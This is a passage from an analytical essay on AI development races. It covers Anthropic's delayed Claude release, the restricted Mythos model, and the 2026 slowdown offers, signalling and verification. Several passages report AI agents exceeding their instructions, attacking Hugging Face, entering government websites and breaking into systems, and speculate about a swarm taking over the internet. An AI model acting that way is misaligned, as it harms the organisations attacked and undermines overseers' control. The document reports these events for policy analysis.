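| Anthropic's rule for careful rivals | In force | Strong evidence that all relevant rivals are careful | Care at least equal to theirs |
| Anthropic in any other close race | No promise of delay | None | Its own planned safeguards, and a pause only if it chooses one |

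## Two models Anthropic held back, and how rivals responded

Anthropic has twice kept a model from general release when it believed the model was ahead of anything publicly available. It said little about its decision in 2022 but announced the one in 2026. Other developers soon had comparable models both times, so the two episodes give some evidence of what companies do when they catch up.

### A standstill that ended with a rumour

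Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its language model, in the spring of 2022. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. In the same passage, Anthropic explains that it rarely published research on making models more capable, and was careful about demonstrating what they could do, because it did not want to speed up the field. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

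In the autumn of 2022, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each had a chatbot that was usable or nearly so. None had released one, each for its own reasons and without any agreement to wait. Google had not opened its conversational model, LaMDA, to the public. At OpenAI, some employees were working on a "super-assistant" while co-founder John Schulman worked separately on a chat interface. OpenAI considered launching an assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, according to a Reuters report that Daily Sabah carried in June 2026.

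In mid-November, OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Sam Altman told his staff to get a competing product ready as fast as they could, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, on November 30, three to four months earlier than it had been considering. Preemption models predict this kind of shift. The account comes from four people whom Reuters did not name. OpenAI could hardly have launched in two weeks without earlier work, so the rumour may have had more effect on when ChatGPT was released than on whether OpenAI built it.

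Google waited a little longer. At a staff meeting in December, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity, since it had had LaMDA for some time. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, replied that Google had similar capabilities but more to lose if something went wrong, because people have to trust its answers. Newsio (2022) reproduced CNBC's account of the meeting, and The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* adds that the two men cited "reputational risk". Google's restraint lasted about two months after its rival's success. By February 2023, it was demonstrating its own chatbot, Bard. The demonstration went badly, and Mollman (2023) described it as "demoralizing" for employees, who wanted to know what the company planned to do. Pichai and Dean may also have exaggerated how close LaMDA was to ChatGPT,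 because they were defending their decision to worried staff.

Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's explanations for the delay are compatible but emphasise different things. In March 2023, 14 weeks after ChatGPT's launch, it stressed safety research and its caution about displaying new capabilities. That July, Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* that employees had feared misuse. According to NDTV, Dario Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that the company had worried about starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build the systems safely.

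All of these explanations came after ChatGPT had shown what an early release could achieve, and by then Anthropic had a reputation for caution to protect. The March 2023 version is probably the best guide to its original thinking, because it came closest to the decision and mentions the delay only in passing, without presenting it as a sacrifice.

Amodei thinks Anthropic's wait probably gained the world a few months. That is plausible, but it depends on when Anthropic could have launched. If Claude was ready for release at the start of September 2022, waiting postponed the open race by three months. Without the rumour, OpenAI might have kept to its March date, and the delay would have been six or seven months. If Claude was not ready until November, waiting gained very little time.

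Both Anthropic in 2023 and Amodei in 2026 treated the arrival of comparable public systems as the point at which Claude could be released. A rival that understood this would have expected Anthropic to hold back while it led and to release Claude once others caught up. The company's current written promise to delay similarly ends when its lead does. Amodei also argued for competing, telling Roose that if Anthropic never shipped anything, the models people used would not be the safe ones. But Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist whom Roose also quotes, worried that commercial pressure would lead Anthropic to release larger and more dangerous models.

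### Could rivals see the restraint?

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats Claude's delayed release as a costly signal. It uses the same four kinds of signal as Quek: tying hands, sinking costs, installment costs, which are paid over time, and reducible costs, which are paid at the outset but may later be recovered. The study counts the delay as an installment cost. By waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic gave up potential revenue and showed that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to spur. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the study, was on OpenAI's board when it was published, and Altman reportedly objected to the study.

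The Reuters account casts doubt on whether this signal could have influenced OpenAI in 2022. OpenAI learned that Anthropic had a chatbot project. It would not have needed to hurry to beat Claude if it had also known, and believed, that Anthropic would let somebody else go first. So either OpenAI didn't know about the restraint or it didn't trust it to last. The leak revealed Anthropic's capability, which made the race look close, but it didn't include reliable news of Anthropic's intentions, which might have calmed the race.

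Amodei said in 2026 that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models". He may have meant that they had seen Claude, or that they had similar models of their own. Either way, they might not have known why Anthropic had not released it.

How much Anthropic expected to lose by the delay is also uncertain. Amodei calls the delay very expensive and says it probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. According to Reuters, the company then spent about three years catching up with OpenAI. But a costly signal shows how much the sender was willing to lose, which depends on what it expected at the time. ChatGPT's popularity upset the plans of much larger companies, so Anthropic may have expected to give up much less than it did.

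Even an outsider who knew about the delay would have had to consider more ordinary explanations. Google was protecting its reputation, and OpenAI had been thinking of launching alongside a better model. Suppose that 90% of careful developers would hold back a system like Claude, and that 60% of careless ones would do the same because the product was unfinished or might embarrass them. An outsider who had given Anthropic a 50% chance of being careful would then raise that to only 60%. The leader in the worked example from *Safety Not Guaranteed* needed 94%, which would require careful developers to be nearly 16 times as likely as careless ones to hold back.

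CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. Both points apply here. Anthropic does not appear to have announced the delay in 2022, and it made no pledge to continue it, so it could end the delay whenever it liked. The delay makes more sense as a signal to people who heard about it later, after OpenAI had already launched, because it gave them some evidence of how Anthropic might act the next time it was ahead.

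### A head start for defenders

The next well-known case came on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a document describing a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to release to the public. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the model could break into the operating systems and browsers that most computers depend on, and Anthropic initially gave just over 40 organisations access so they could start repairing weaknesses. Axios also notes that no regulator forced the company to restrict access.

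*The Deferral Trap* describes the programme, called Project Glasswing, as an attempt to let defenders get ahead before less responsible actors gained similar capabilities. Anthropic had therefore partially deployed the model, giving access only to selected partners.

Project Glasswing's value depends on how long the head start lasts. In an invented example, the partners repair half of the remaining flaws every two months. If attackers get an equally capable model after one month, about 71% of the flaws are still open, compared with 25% after four months and about 9% after seven. Even if the leader expects attackers to be completely reckless once they catch up, it can make the tie less dangerous by helping to get flaws fixed beforehand. The race models leave out this possibility because in them a leader's waiting does nothing to protect potential victims from a rival's system.

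### How quickly others caught up

The first sign of catch-up came within weeks. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, and the model completed it in 3 of 10 runs. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the result can't show whether GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos Preview. It does show that Anthropic was not the only company whose model could sometimes complete a long simulated attack. A practice network may be easier to attack than a real one with people defending it.

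GPT-5.5 was publicly available by June, so OpenAI did not answer Anthropic's restricted release by limiting this model to selected organisations.

Anthropic itself released a model more widely in June. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 to all users but restricted Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Fable 5 had safeguards meant to prevent misuse, including cyberattacks. Before the launch, the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards.

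Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing the safeguards across a wide range of cyber tasks. But it says people will probably find one eventually. Anthropic planned to make successful attacks narrow or expensive and to detect the rest by monitoring use, so it began keeping customer data for 30 days. These measures give less assurance than a model that lacks the dangerous skills.

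On June 12, days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Mitchell (2026) explains in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* that the company switched off both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5. It replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic may be right about the demonstration, but that doesn't show that GPT-5.5 could match Mythos's most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in playing the problem down.

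The Commerce Department later lifted the restrictions. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, under a separate approval. *Fable's Return and Fallout* dates Fable 5's return to July 1, 19 days after the order.

Meanwhile, the government had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in phases. Techzine reports that two White House offices made the request, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. Altman told employees that only selected partners had access at first, and that the government was approving customers one at a time.

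OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, followed in September. OpenAI classed it as Critical in cybersecurity, released a version that refused advanced cyber requests, and limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. This resembled Anthropic's approach with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though OpenAI offered different levels of access to one model.

These companies' restrictions can't stop other developers from catching up and releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The UK institute estimated that such models trail the frontier on cyber tasks by four to seven months. Counting from April 7, that lag would put open models at Mythos Preview's level between early August and early November 2026, though a lag measured across many tasks may not hold for an unusually strong model. Techzine wrote in the summer that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company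 Z.ai, was already fairly close to GPT-5.5.

### Who imposed the limits

The next table separates what developers chose from what the US government asked for or ordered.

| Model | First general or restricted release | Who could use it | Main known source of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Just over 40 organisations at first | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | Public by June 2026 | The public | No restriction to selected customers |
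| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | The public, with safeguards on cyber tasks | Anthropic; the US government for the suspension |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Glasswing partners | Anthropic; the US government for the suspension |
| GPT-5.6 | Summer 2026 | Selected partners at first | US government request |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | The public, but only a few testers for full cyber functions | OpenAI |

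Most of these developers chose or accepted some form of partial deployment as their models became more dangerous. But the table only modestly supports the idea that a rival will choose to be careful at a tie. GPT-5.5 is the earliest test of OpenAI's response, and OpenAI made it widely available. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, but at the government's request. Astra is the best example of OpenAI's own caution, but OpenAI made its decision about Astra after the government had shown that it would intervene if it disliked a release. OpenAI's written safety rules also called for strong safeguards on a Critical model.

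Liability and limited computing capacity could also have contributed. A company whose model helps a criminal may face claims for damages, and a company short of chips loses less by serving only forty customers than one that could serve everyone. It is unclear how much either factor mattered in these releases. Both would make a restriction weaker evidence of concern for safety, because a developer with little such concern might choose it too.

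If a leader thinks the government will restrict any sufficiently dangerous model, it can wait without trusting its rival's intentions. However, the government's pressure in June fell unevenly. Anthropic lost the use of its two newest models while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on the market. Anthropic complained that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called the directive an escalation in how the United States uses export controls. A leader could reasonably fear that such an intervention would stop its own deployment and leave a competitor's untouched.

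American officials also have much less influence over foreign developers. Techzine reports that the Chinese security firm Qihoo 360 described Mythos as effectively a "cyber-nuclear weapon" and was said to have a bug-finding system that surpassed the model. Qihoo 360 sells security products, so the claim needs independent testing, but it suggests that at least one firm saw Anthropic's announcement as a target to beat.

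### Private restraint and public restraint

In 2022, OpenAI could learn of Anthropic's chatbot without learning why Anthropic had not released it. But after the Mythos announcement, rivals knew that the model existed, roughly what it could do, and that Anthropic was restricting access to it for safety reasons.

Rivals were free to reject those reasons, and Altman called the restricted release "fear-based marketing", according to Axios. After the later general release, Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI companies, argued that Anthropic had simply added some guardrails and put its new model on sale. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he compares the episode with OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model that it described as too dangerous to release.

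The criticism has some force, even if Anthropic was sincere. Suppose a restriction costs a company $500 million in sales but brings publicity worth $450 million. The net cost is only $50 million, which a company might accept without caring much about safety. Private restraint brings no publicity, so it may cost more, but rivals can't learn anything from restraint they don't know about. A developer that wants to be believed needs to show restraint publicly and lose more from it than it gains by looking careful.

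Announcing that a model is being held back also reveals what it can do. A rival that reads about an AI system finding serious flaws in major software learns that this is possible and may put more resources into it. The announcement might reassure a rival that feared an immediate public release, but it might also spur on one that hadn't known how far ahead the leader was. CSET notes that signals can unintentionally harm the sender. This may have happened to Anthropic if its warnings about Mythos made the government more anxious about Fable 5, though the government didn't give detailed reasons that would confirm this.

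A restricted release also doesn't mean that the developer has slowed its research, so rivals could not conclude from it that Anthropic was delaying its next model. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI wrote nearly all of the company's code, according to Axios. If Anthropic used Mythos Preview for such work while competitors had no access to it, keeping the model off the market could have widened its lead over them.

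In Fudenberg and Koh's models, slower development or a permanent stop reassures the rival. Anthropic's decisions in 2022 and 2026 restrained deployment, and neither included a public commitment to slow development. This difference matters most for developers who would respond to a pause by pausing themselves. A rival that wanted to reciprocate would have had no reason to do more than restrict its own releases.

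### What the decisions don't reveal

The race models suggest that a leader will wait if it expects both sides to be careful once they are tied. Neither decision is a clean test of this, because Anthropic's stated reasons involve a different kind of expectation.

Amodei later said that in 2022 Anthropic was worried about how others would respond to its own release. *Safety Not Guaranteed* assumes that the laggard learns at the same speed whatever the leader deploys, so a launch can't speed it up. With chatbots, a launch did speed up a rival. Google had been withholding LaMDA, but it demonstrated Bard within about three months of ChatGPT's launch. A leader that fears speeding up its rivals may hold back even if it thinks they will be reckless when they catch up.

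In 2026, Project Glasswing's stated purpose was based on the assumption that less responsible actors would eventually obtain similar capabilities. According to the race models, a leader this pessimistic about what happens when rivals catch up should be more inclined to deploy early. Anthropic instead gave defenders early access and kept the model from the public. This makes sense if repairs made before rivals catch up reduce the harm afterwards, even if the leader has no confidence that rivals will show restraint.

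Anthropic's restraint may also reflect who was making the decisions. Marcus points out that several people who signed OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, including Amodei, later moved to Anthropic. Leaders who already preferred gradual release might have held back Claude and Mythos Preview whatever they expected other companies to do. We can't tell from two decisions by the same company whether they resulted from that preference or from a calculation about rivals.

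Better evidence would be a forecast of rivals' behaviour that Anthropic wrote before deciding, and a change of plan when that forecast changed but the model's danger did not. The weeks between April and June 2026 come close, because a rival's model became more competitive and Anthropic then made a wider release. But Anthropic was also preparing and testing Fable 5's safeguards during those weeks, so it might have released the model in June because OpenAI was catching up, because it thought the safeguards were ready, or both.

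## The slowdown offers of September to December 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond restricting releases and delayed some of their own training. By then, the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, so this period offers better evidence than earlier episodes of how developers behave when tied.

Until then, offers to slow down had been conditional. In January, Hassabis and Amodei said they would favour a slowdown if every competitor joined. On June 4, Anthropic called on the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause frontier research, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). The phrase Amodei used in September came from *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July. These offers required almost no sacrifice, and a developer that meant to keep racing could have made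 them too.

### Amodei's three steps and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed on September 12 that companies improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One reason was that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He had seen little sense in calls for a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, but he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

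His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company gives independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access to check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

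Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone. Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk also backed Amodei, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Hassabis expressed support. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, while pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

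In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and, in some cases, accessed government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. On September 28, it also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Associated Press (2026) that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

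Both companies kept selling new products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists another Anthropic model and a new ChatGPT interface on October 7, and a workplace agent from Google the next day. This was consistent with the essay, which said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. But rivals who looked only at the companies' products would have seen little sign of a slowdown.

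### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's answer

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for federal legislation and described what Anthropic had already done by itself:

- It had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of building a language model.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable.
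- It had paused the general release of new frontier models.
- It had pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces the paragraph on pretraining. A Reuters report published by CNA, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, confirms all four points. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) separately confirms the pause in general releases.

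The delay is narrower than some headlines suggested. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Smaller research projects have continued and will make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic also released updated versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9 despite the pause in releases. Tech Trenches describes the pause as a hold on some newer models until Anthropic improves its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse.

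OpenAI responded within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Society could relax these limits as safety methods improved. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman did not offer to match Anthropic's delay or its 14-day wait. They said OpenAI's pause in September had come at "a real competitive cost" and complained that they were making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

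That complaint describes the problem of an assurance game. A developer can match its rivals' caution only if it can see what they do, and OpenAI said it couldn't.

Google is the least certain case. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is weak evidence because it is a repost, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models from mid-October, ending with Gemini 4 Neon on November 18. Google does not appear to have announced a delay by early December. Neon came out 12 days before Amodei's second essay, so its release can't have been a response to that essay. Google could have learned of Anthropic's delay from a stock-market filing on October 26, but by then it had probably done most of the work on Neon. Whether Google changes the timing of its next large training run will be a better test.

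### Which steps cost something

The table sorts the steps by what they would tell a rival.

| Step | Kind of signal | Depends on rivals? | Follows an incident? | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements of January and June | Cheap talk | Yes | No | Nobody |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | A promise that becomes costlier as access grows | No | Partly | The evaluators |
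| OpenAI's training pause | Costly | No | Yes | OpenAI |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | Costly | No | Partly | The public can see the delay but not the reason |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Costly | No | No, according to Amodei | Mainly Anthropic |
| Anthropic's pause in general releases | Costly | No | None known | The public, in part |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Slightly costly | No | None known | Anthropic, and evaluators with enough access |
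| Proposed federal law | Cheap talk until Congress passes it | It would bind all frontier companies | Partly | Regulators, if it passes |

None of these steps is a binding commitment. Anthropic and OpenAI can each end their pauses when they choose, and Anthropic calls its 14-day wait an experiment. Giving evaluators access comes closest to a binding commitment, because a company would have to expel them publicly and they might publish what they had seen.

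The steps that companies took after incidents are weaker evidence of how they would treat a rival. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A company whose agents have just entered government websites has legal and commercial reasons to stop, whatever it thinks about the race. OpenAI's pause is still some evidence of restraint at a near tie, because OpenAI stopped while close competitors carried on. But a rival can't infer from the pause that OpenAI would also slow down without an incident.

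Amodei seems to have had this distinction in mind. He wrote that Anthropic had delayed to hold itself to a higher standard, not because of an incident or any credible concern about one. He also hoped that other companies would find its steps useful. If his account is accurate, the pretraining delay is the clearest case in these months of a developer slowing down partly to influence others.

How far the delay set Anthropic back is harder to judge. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its closest rival and that rival kept going, the delay would use up nearly half of the lead. But Anthropic has given up more of its lead before, by Amodei's account. He wrote in October that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months.

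Anthropic also gained something from looking careful. The company had listed its shares on November 19, and they closed 15.9% higher on the day of the second essay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches cautions that the shares were joining a set of stock indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them, so the essay's effect is unknown. The rise makes it harder to argue that investors saw the delay as a serious loss, though it does not show that the delay did no harm.

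The staff moves may be the step that required the biggest sacrifice. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that these transfers made the episode more than a delay. Anthropic could move people back, but a company that only wanted good publicity would have little reason to take so many of them off its next product.

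Amodei also describes a way to influence rivals that doesn't depend on how they interpret Anthropic's intentions. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do this. This changes what rivals gain from being careful, as well as what they believe. It should work best for practices that candidates can see and care about, such as admitting evaluators, and less well for delaying a training run. The responses so far fit that pattern, since OpenAI quickly matched the evaluators but has not matched the delay. Admitting evaluators is also a smaller sacrifice than delaying a training run, which would explain the same result.

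### How a waiting period limits speed

Amodei wants Congress to replace the 14-day wait with a legally required one of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more powerful new model to develop later ones, with narrow exceptions for safety work. He compares the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. The rule is meant to keep people involved and give them time to study a model before it helps build the next one.

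In an invented example, a company needs 120 days to develop its next model with the tools it already has. A new model would speed up that work by a factor s. If the company must wait w days before using it, work continues at the old speed during the wait and at the new speed afterwards, so the total time is

120/s + w × (1 − 1/s),

as long as the wait is no longer than 120 days.

| Speed-up from the new model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
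|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 96 days | 99 days | 108 days | 114 days |
| 2 times | 60 days | 67 days | 90 days | 105 days |
| 10 times | 12 days | 25 days | 66 days | 93 days |

The rule has a larger effect the more new models speed up research. With a speed-up of 1.25 times, Anthropic's voluntary wait would slow it by about three days per model, so the wait is a weak signal at present. With a speed-up of ten times, the voluntary wait would double the length of a cycle, and a 90-day wait would make the cycle nearly eight times as long. A fixed delay therefore restrains AI that builds its own successors much more than ordinary research.

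The example also shows where companies would be tempted to cheat. At a tenfold speed-up, a company that ignored a 90-day rule could finish seven cycles in the time a rival that obeyed it took to finish one. Companies would also be tempted to count capability work as safety work, since the same model could do both and each company would decide which was which. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic makes that decision for itself under its own rule.

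Amodei's proposed law would also require companies to assess risks before training or using a frontier model internally, submit to independent testing, and admit evaluators. A regulator could block a model that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. OpenAI also wants thresholds that a developer may cross only after showing that it has made its models safe enough, but it has not said what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the standards.

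### Who could verify a slowdown

Hardly anyone outside Anthropic could have confirmed its delay from the announcement alone. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day training starts. The October filing is some evidence of the delay, because Anthropic told investors there that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect it better against theft. Given the legal risk of misleading investors, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did delay something. The filing also shows that the company decided on the delay at least five weeks before Amodei presented it as an example to others.

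The pause in general releases is easier for outsiders to observe, but if research continues, it lengthens the company's deployment lag, which makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model. Musk's suggestion to withhold capabilities without slowing research would have this effect, as would the proposal in Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I.* (2026) to test AI models as thoroughly as new medicines before release without restricting research. Delaying only releases protects the public from misuse, but it gives rivals less reason to believe that anyone has slowed down.

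Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. He cites as a precedent the supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, his September plan would give evaluators access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and let them publish their findings with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security. With that access, they could confirm when a training run began and whether researchers had used a new model too early.

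Anthropic has begun working with evaluators. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This suggests that evaluators can measure the pace of progress, which is what rivals most need to know. But Mowshowitz finds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

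OpenAI offers a different kind of evidence. It has decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Language models read text in short pieces called tokens. If pᵢ is the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes comparisons hard. Even the way a model divides text into tokens can change the result. If two models both give a passage a total probability of 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, one that divides it into 100 tokens has a perplexity of 16, while one that divides it into 200 has a perplexity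 of 4, although they predict the passage equally well. Measuring per character on an agreed text would remove this difference, but someone would have to choose the text and keep it out of training data.

A common measure would help developers agree on where a threshold lies and make a rival less likely to mistake careful behaviour for a breach. But perplexity measures how capable a model is and doesn't show whether its developer is holding back. In the race model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, showing that a race is close can make both sides cut safety. OpenAI's other proposed test fits the problem better, because developers would have to show, before they pass the first threshold, that people can still monitor what their models are doing.

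### Cartels, incumbents and China

Some critics of the September endorsements called them a cartel. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and customers lose something if companies agree to improve their products more slowly. A company may still slow down on its own. Antitrust law therefore steers developers away from conditional agreements, which give the most assurance, and towards slowing down alone. A public offer to slow down if others do does not fit clearly into either category.

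Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination would be legally difficult. He suggested that governments could host the discussions and grant limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety. A law that set the same limits for every company would avoid the problem, since nobody would need a private agreement. The cartel charge also applies less to admitting evaluators, which restricts nobody's output, than to a private limit on training with no outside check, which would deserve suspicion.

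Other critics think the rules would protect the companies that are already ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that requirements only rich laboratories can afford would let those laboratories write the rules and shut others out. He adds that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulators in check. In 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this kind of regulatory capture. The charge gained force in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked and an Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

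The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly out of sight, while the argument over AI is public and the public is wary of the industry. Amodei's proposals are also not quite what an incumbent seeking protection would want, since he wants states to remain free to set stricter rules and says that obeying the law should not shield a company from liability for harm. The timing of Anthropic's appeals looks more self-interested. Fudan University notes that Anthropic's call in June for a pause came days after the company had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing. This evidence doesn't establish Anthropic's motives, but a rival could reasonably give less weight to its statements than to its staff transfers.

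Competition with China is the main argument against any American slowdown. Trump rejected the idea in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A six-week delay to the most advanced American model would use up 12% to 23% of such a lead. The lead would survive one such delay, but the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September would use up all of it unless Chinese developers also slowed down.

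He proposes slowing them by other means, mainly by keeping advanced chips out of China, while governments explore cooperation. To a Chinese developer, this may not look like restraint. The state-run *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance. American rivals could read the essay as an offer to be careful together, but Chinese readers saw a leader trying to lengthen its lead.

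Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, draws the opposite lesson from the same short lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which the United States can't gain without a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, he would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. In the terms used here, the pause would be a costly signal to a foreign rival. Anthropic's six weeks were too short to serve that purpose, and its support for chip controls was too prominent.

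## Agreements that settle in advance what happens at catch-up

AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they can't safely slow the AI race on their own, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Voluntary pledges left each company free to resume development whenever it liked. An agreement could settle in advance what the leader and the laggard will do when the laggard catches up, or give the laggard a reason to stay behind.

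### Sharing technology to keep the gap open

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a bargain in which the laggard gives up a dangerous line of research and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

In the model, two states decide in each period whether to pay for research. Research can produce a discovery, but it can also cause a failure that harms both states. Any discovery that moves the frontier may be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race and gives its owner a lasting advantage. Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery that it has already tested, so the gap stays the same. It does not share transformative AI.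 If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both do what they would have done without a pact, which is usually to race.

The leader gains a certain victory and suffers fewer failures, while the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Neither needs an outside enforcer, because the laggard's threat to start racing stays as strong as on the first day. Cash payments often don't preserve that threat. If the leader pays the laggard not to race, the gap widens until the laggard is no longer a threat, and the leader can then stop paying. The laggard foresees this and would rather race while it still has a chance, so the deal may never begin. Stafford and Trager find that cash can still work in some cases, for instance when discoveries are rare and the gap widens slowly.

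The next table uses the same parameter values as the paper's main chart, where losing the race costs a state four times as much per period as doing research. The figures are new calculations from the model's rules and reproduce the chart's pattern. Gains are in units of one period's research cost.

| Gap, in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from keeping the pact | Leader's gain from sharing a discovery |
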